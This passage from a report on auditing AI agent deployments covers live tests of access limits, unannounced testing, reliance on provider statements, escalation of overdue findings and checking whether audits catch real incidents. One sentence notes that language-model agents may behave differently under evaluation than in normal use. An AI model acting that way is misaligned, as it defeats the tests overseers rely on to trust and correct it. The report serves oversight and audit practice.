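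Live tests address much of this objection. The owner in the example had a sensible design document and an honest engineer, but the gateway still accepted 372 calls after the limit, which better documents wouldn't have prevented.

Owners who know the auditor will revoke one identity on one connection may fix only that case, so the auditor should vary the conditions and run some tests without notice. The auditor can't test some objectives directly. For example, the company can't watch its model provider delete old prompts, so it has to rely on the provider's documents and statements.

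Tests of the agent's own behavior are hard to interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. Agents based on language models may also behave differently during an evaluation than in normal use. The auditor can be more confident in a test of a fixed rule, such as one that blocks writes to the repository's main branch.

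Even a good test accomplishes little if nobody acts on the result. The NASA Office of Inspector General found 11 controls in one NASA system that the agency had assessed as "other than satisfied" without preparing a repair plan or recording a risk decision. Federal and NASA policies required one or the other. In the example company, an overdue HIGH finding goes to the chief executive, who must either stop the affected part of the deployment or sign a statement accepting the risk.

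The company can also check whether its audits find real problems. After each incident or outside report, the auditor looks up the objective that failed and its last test result. If three out of four such objectives had recently passed their tests, the tests are probably too easy or too predictable.
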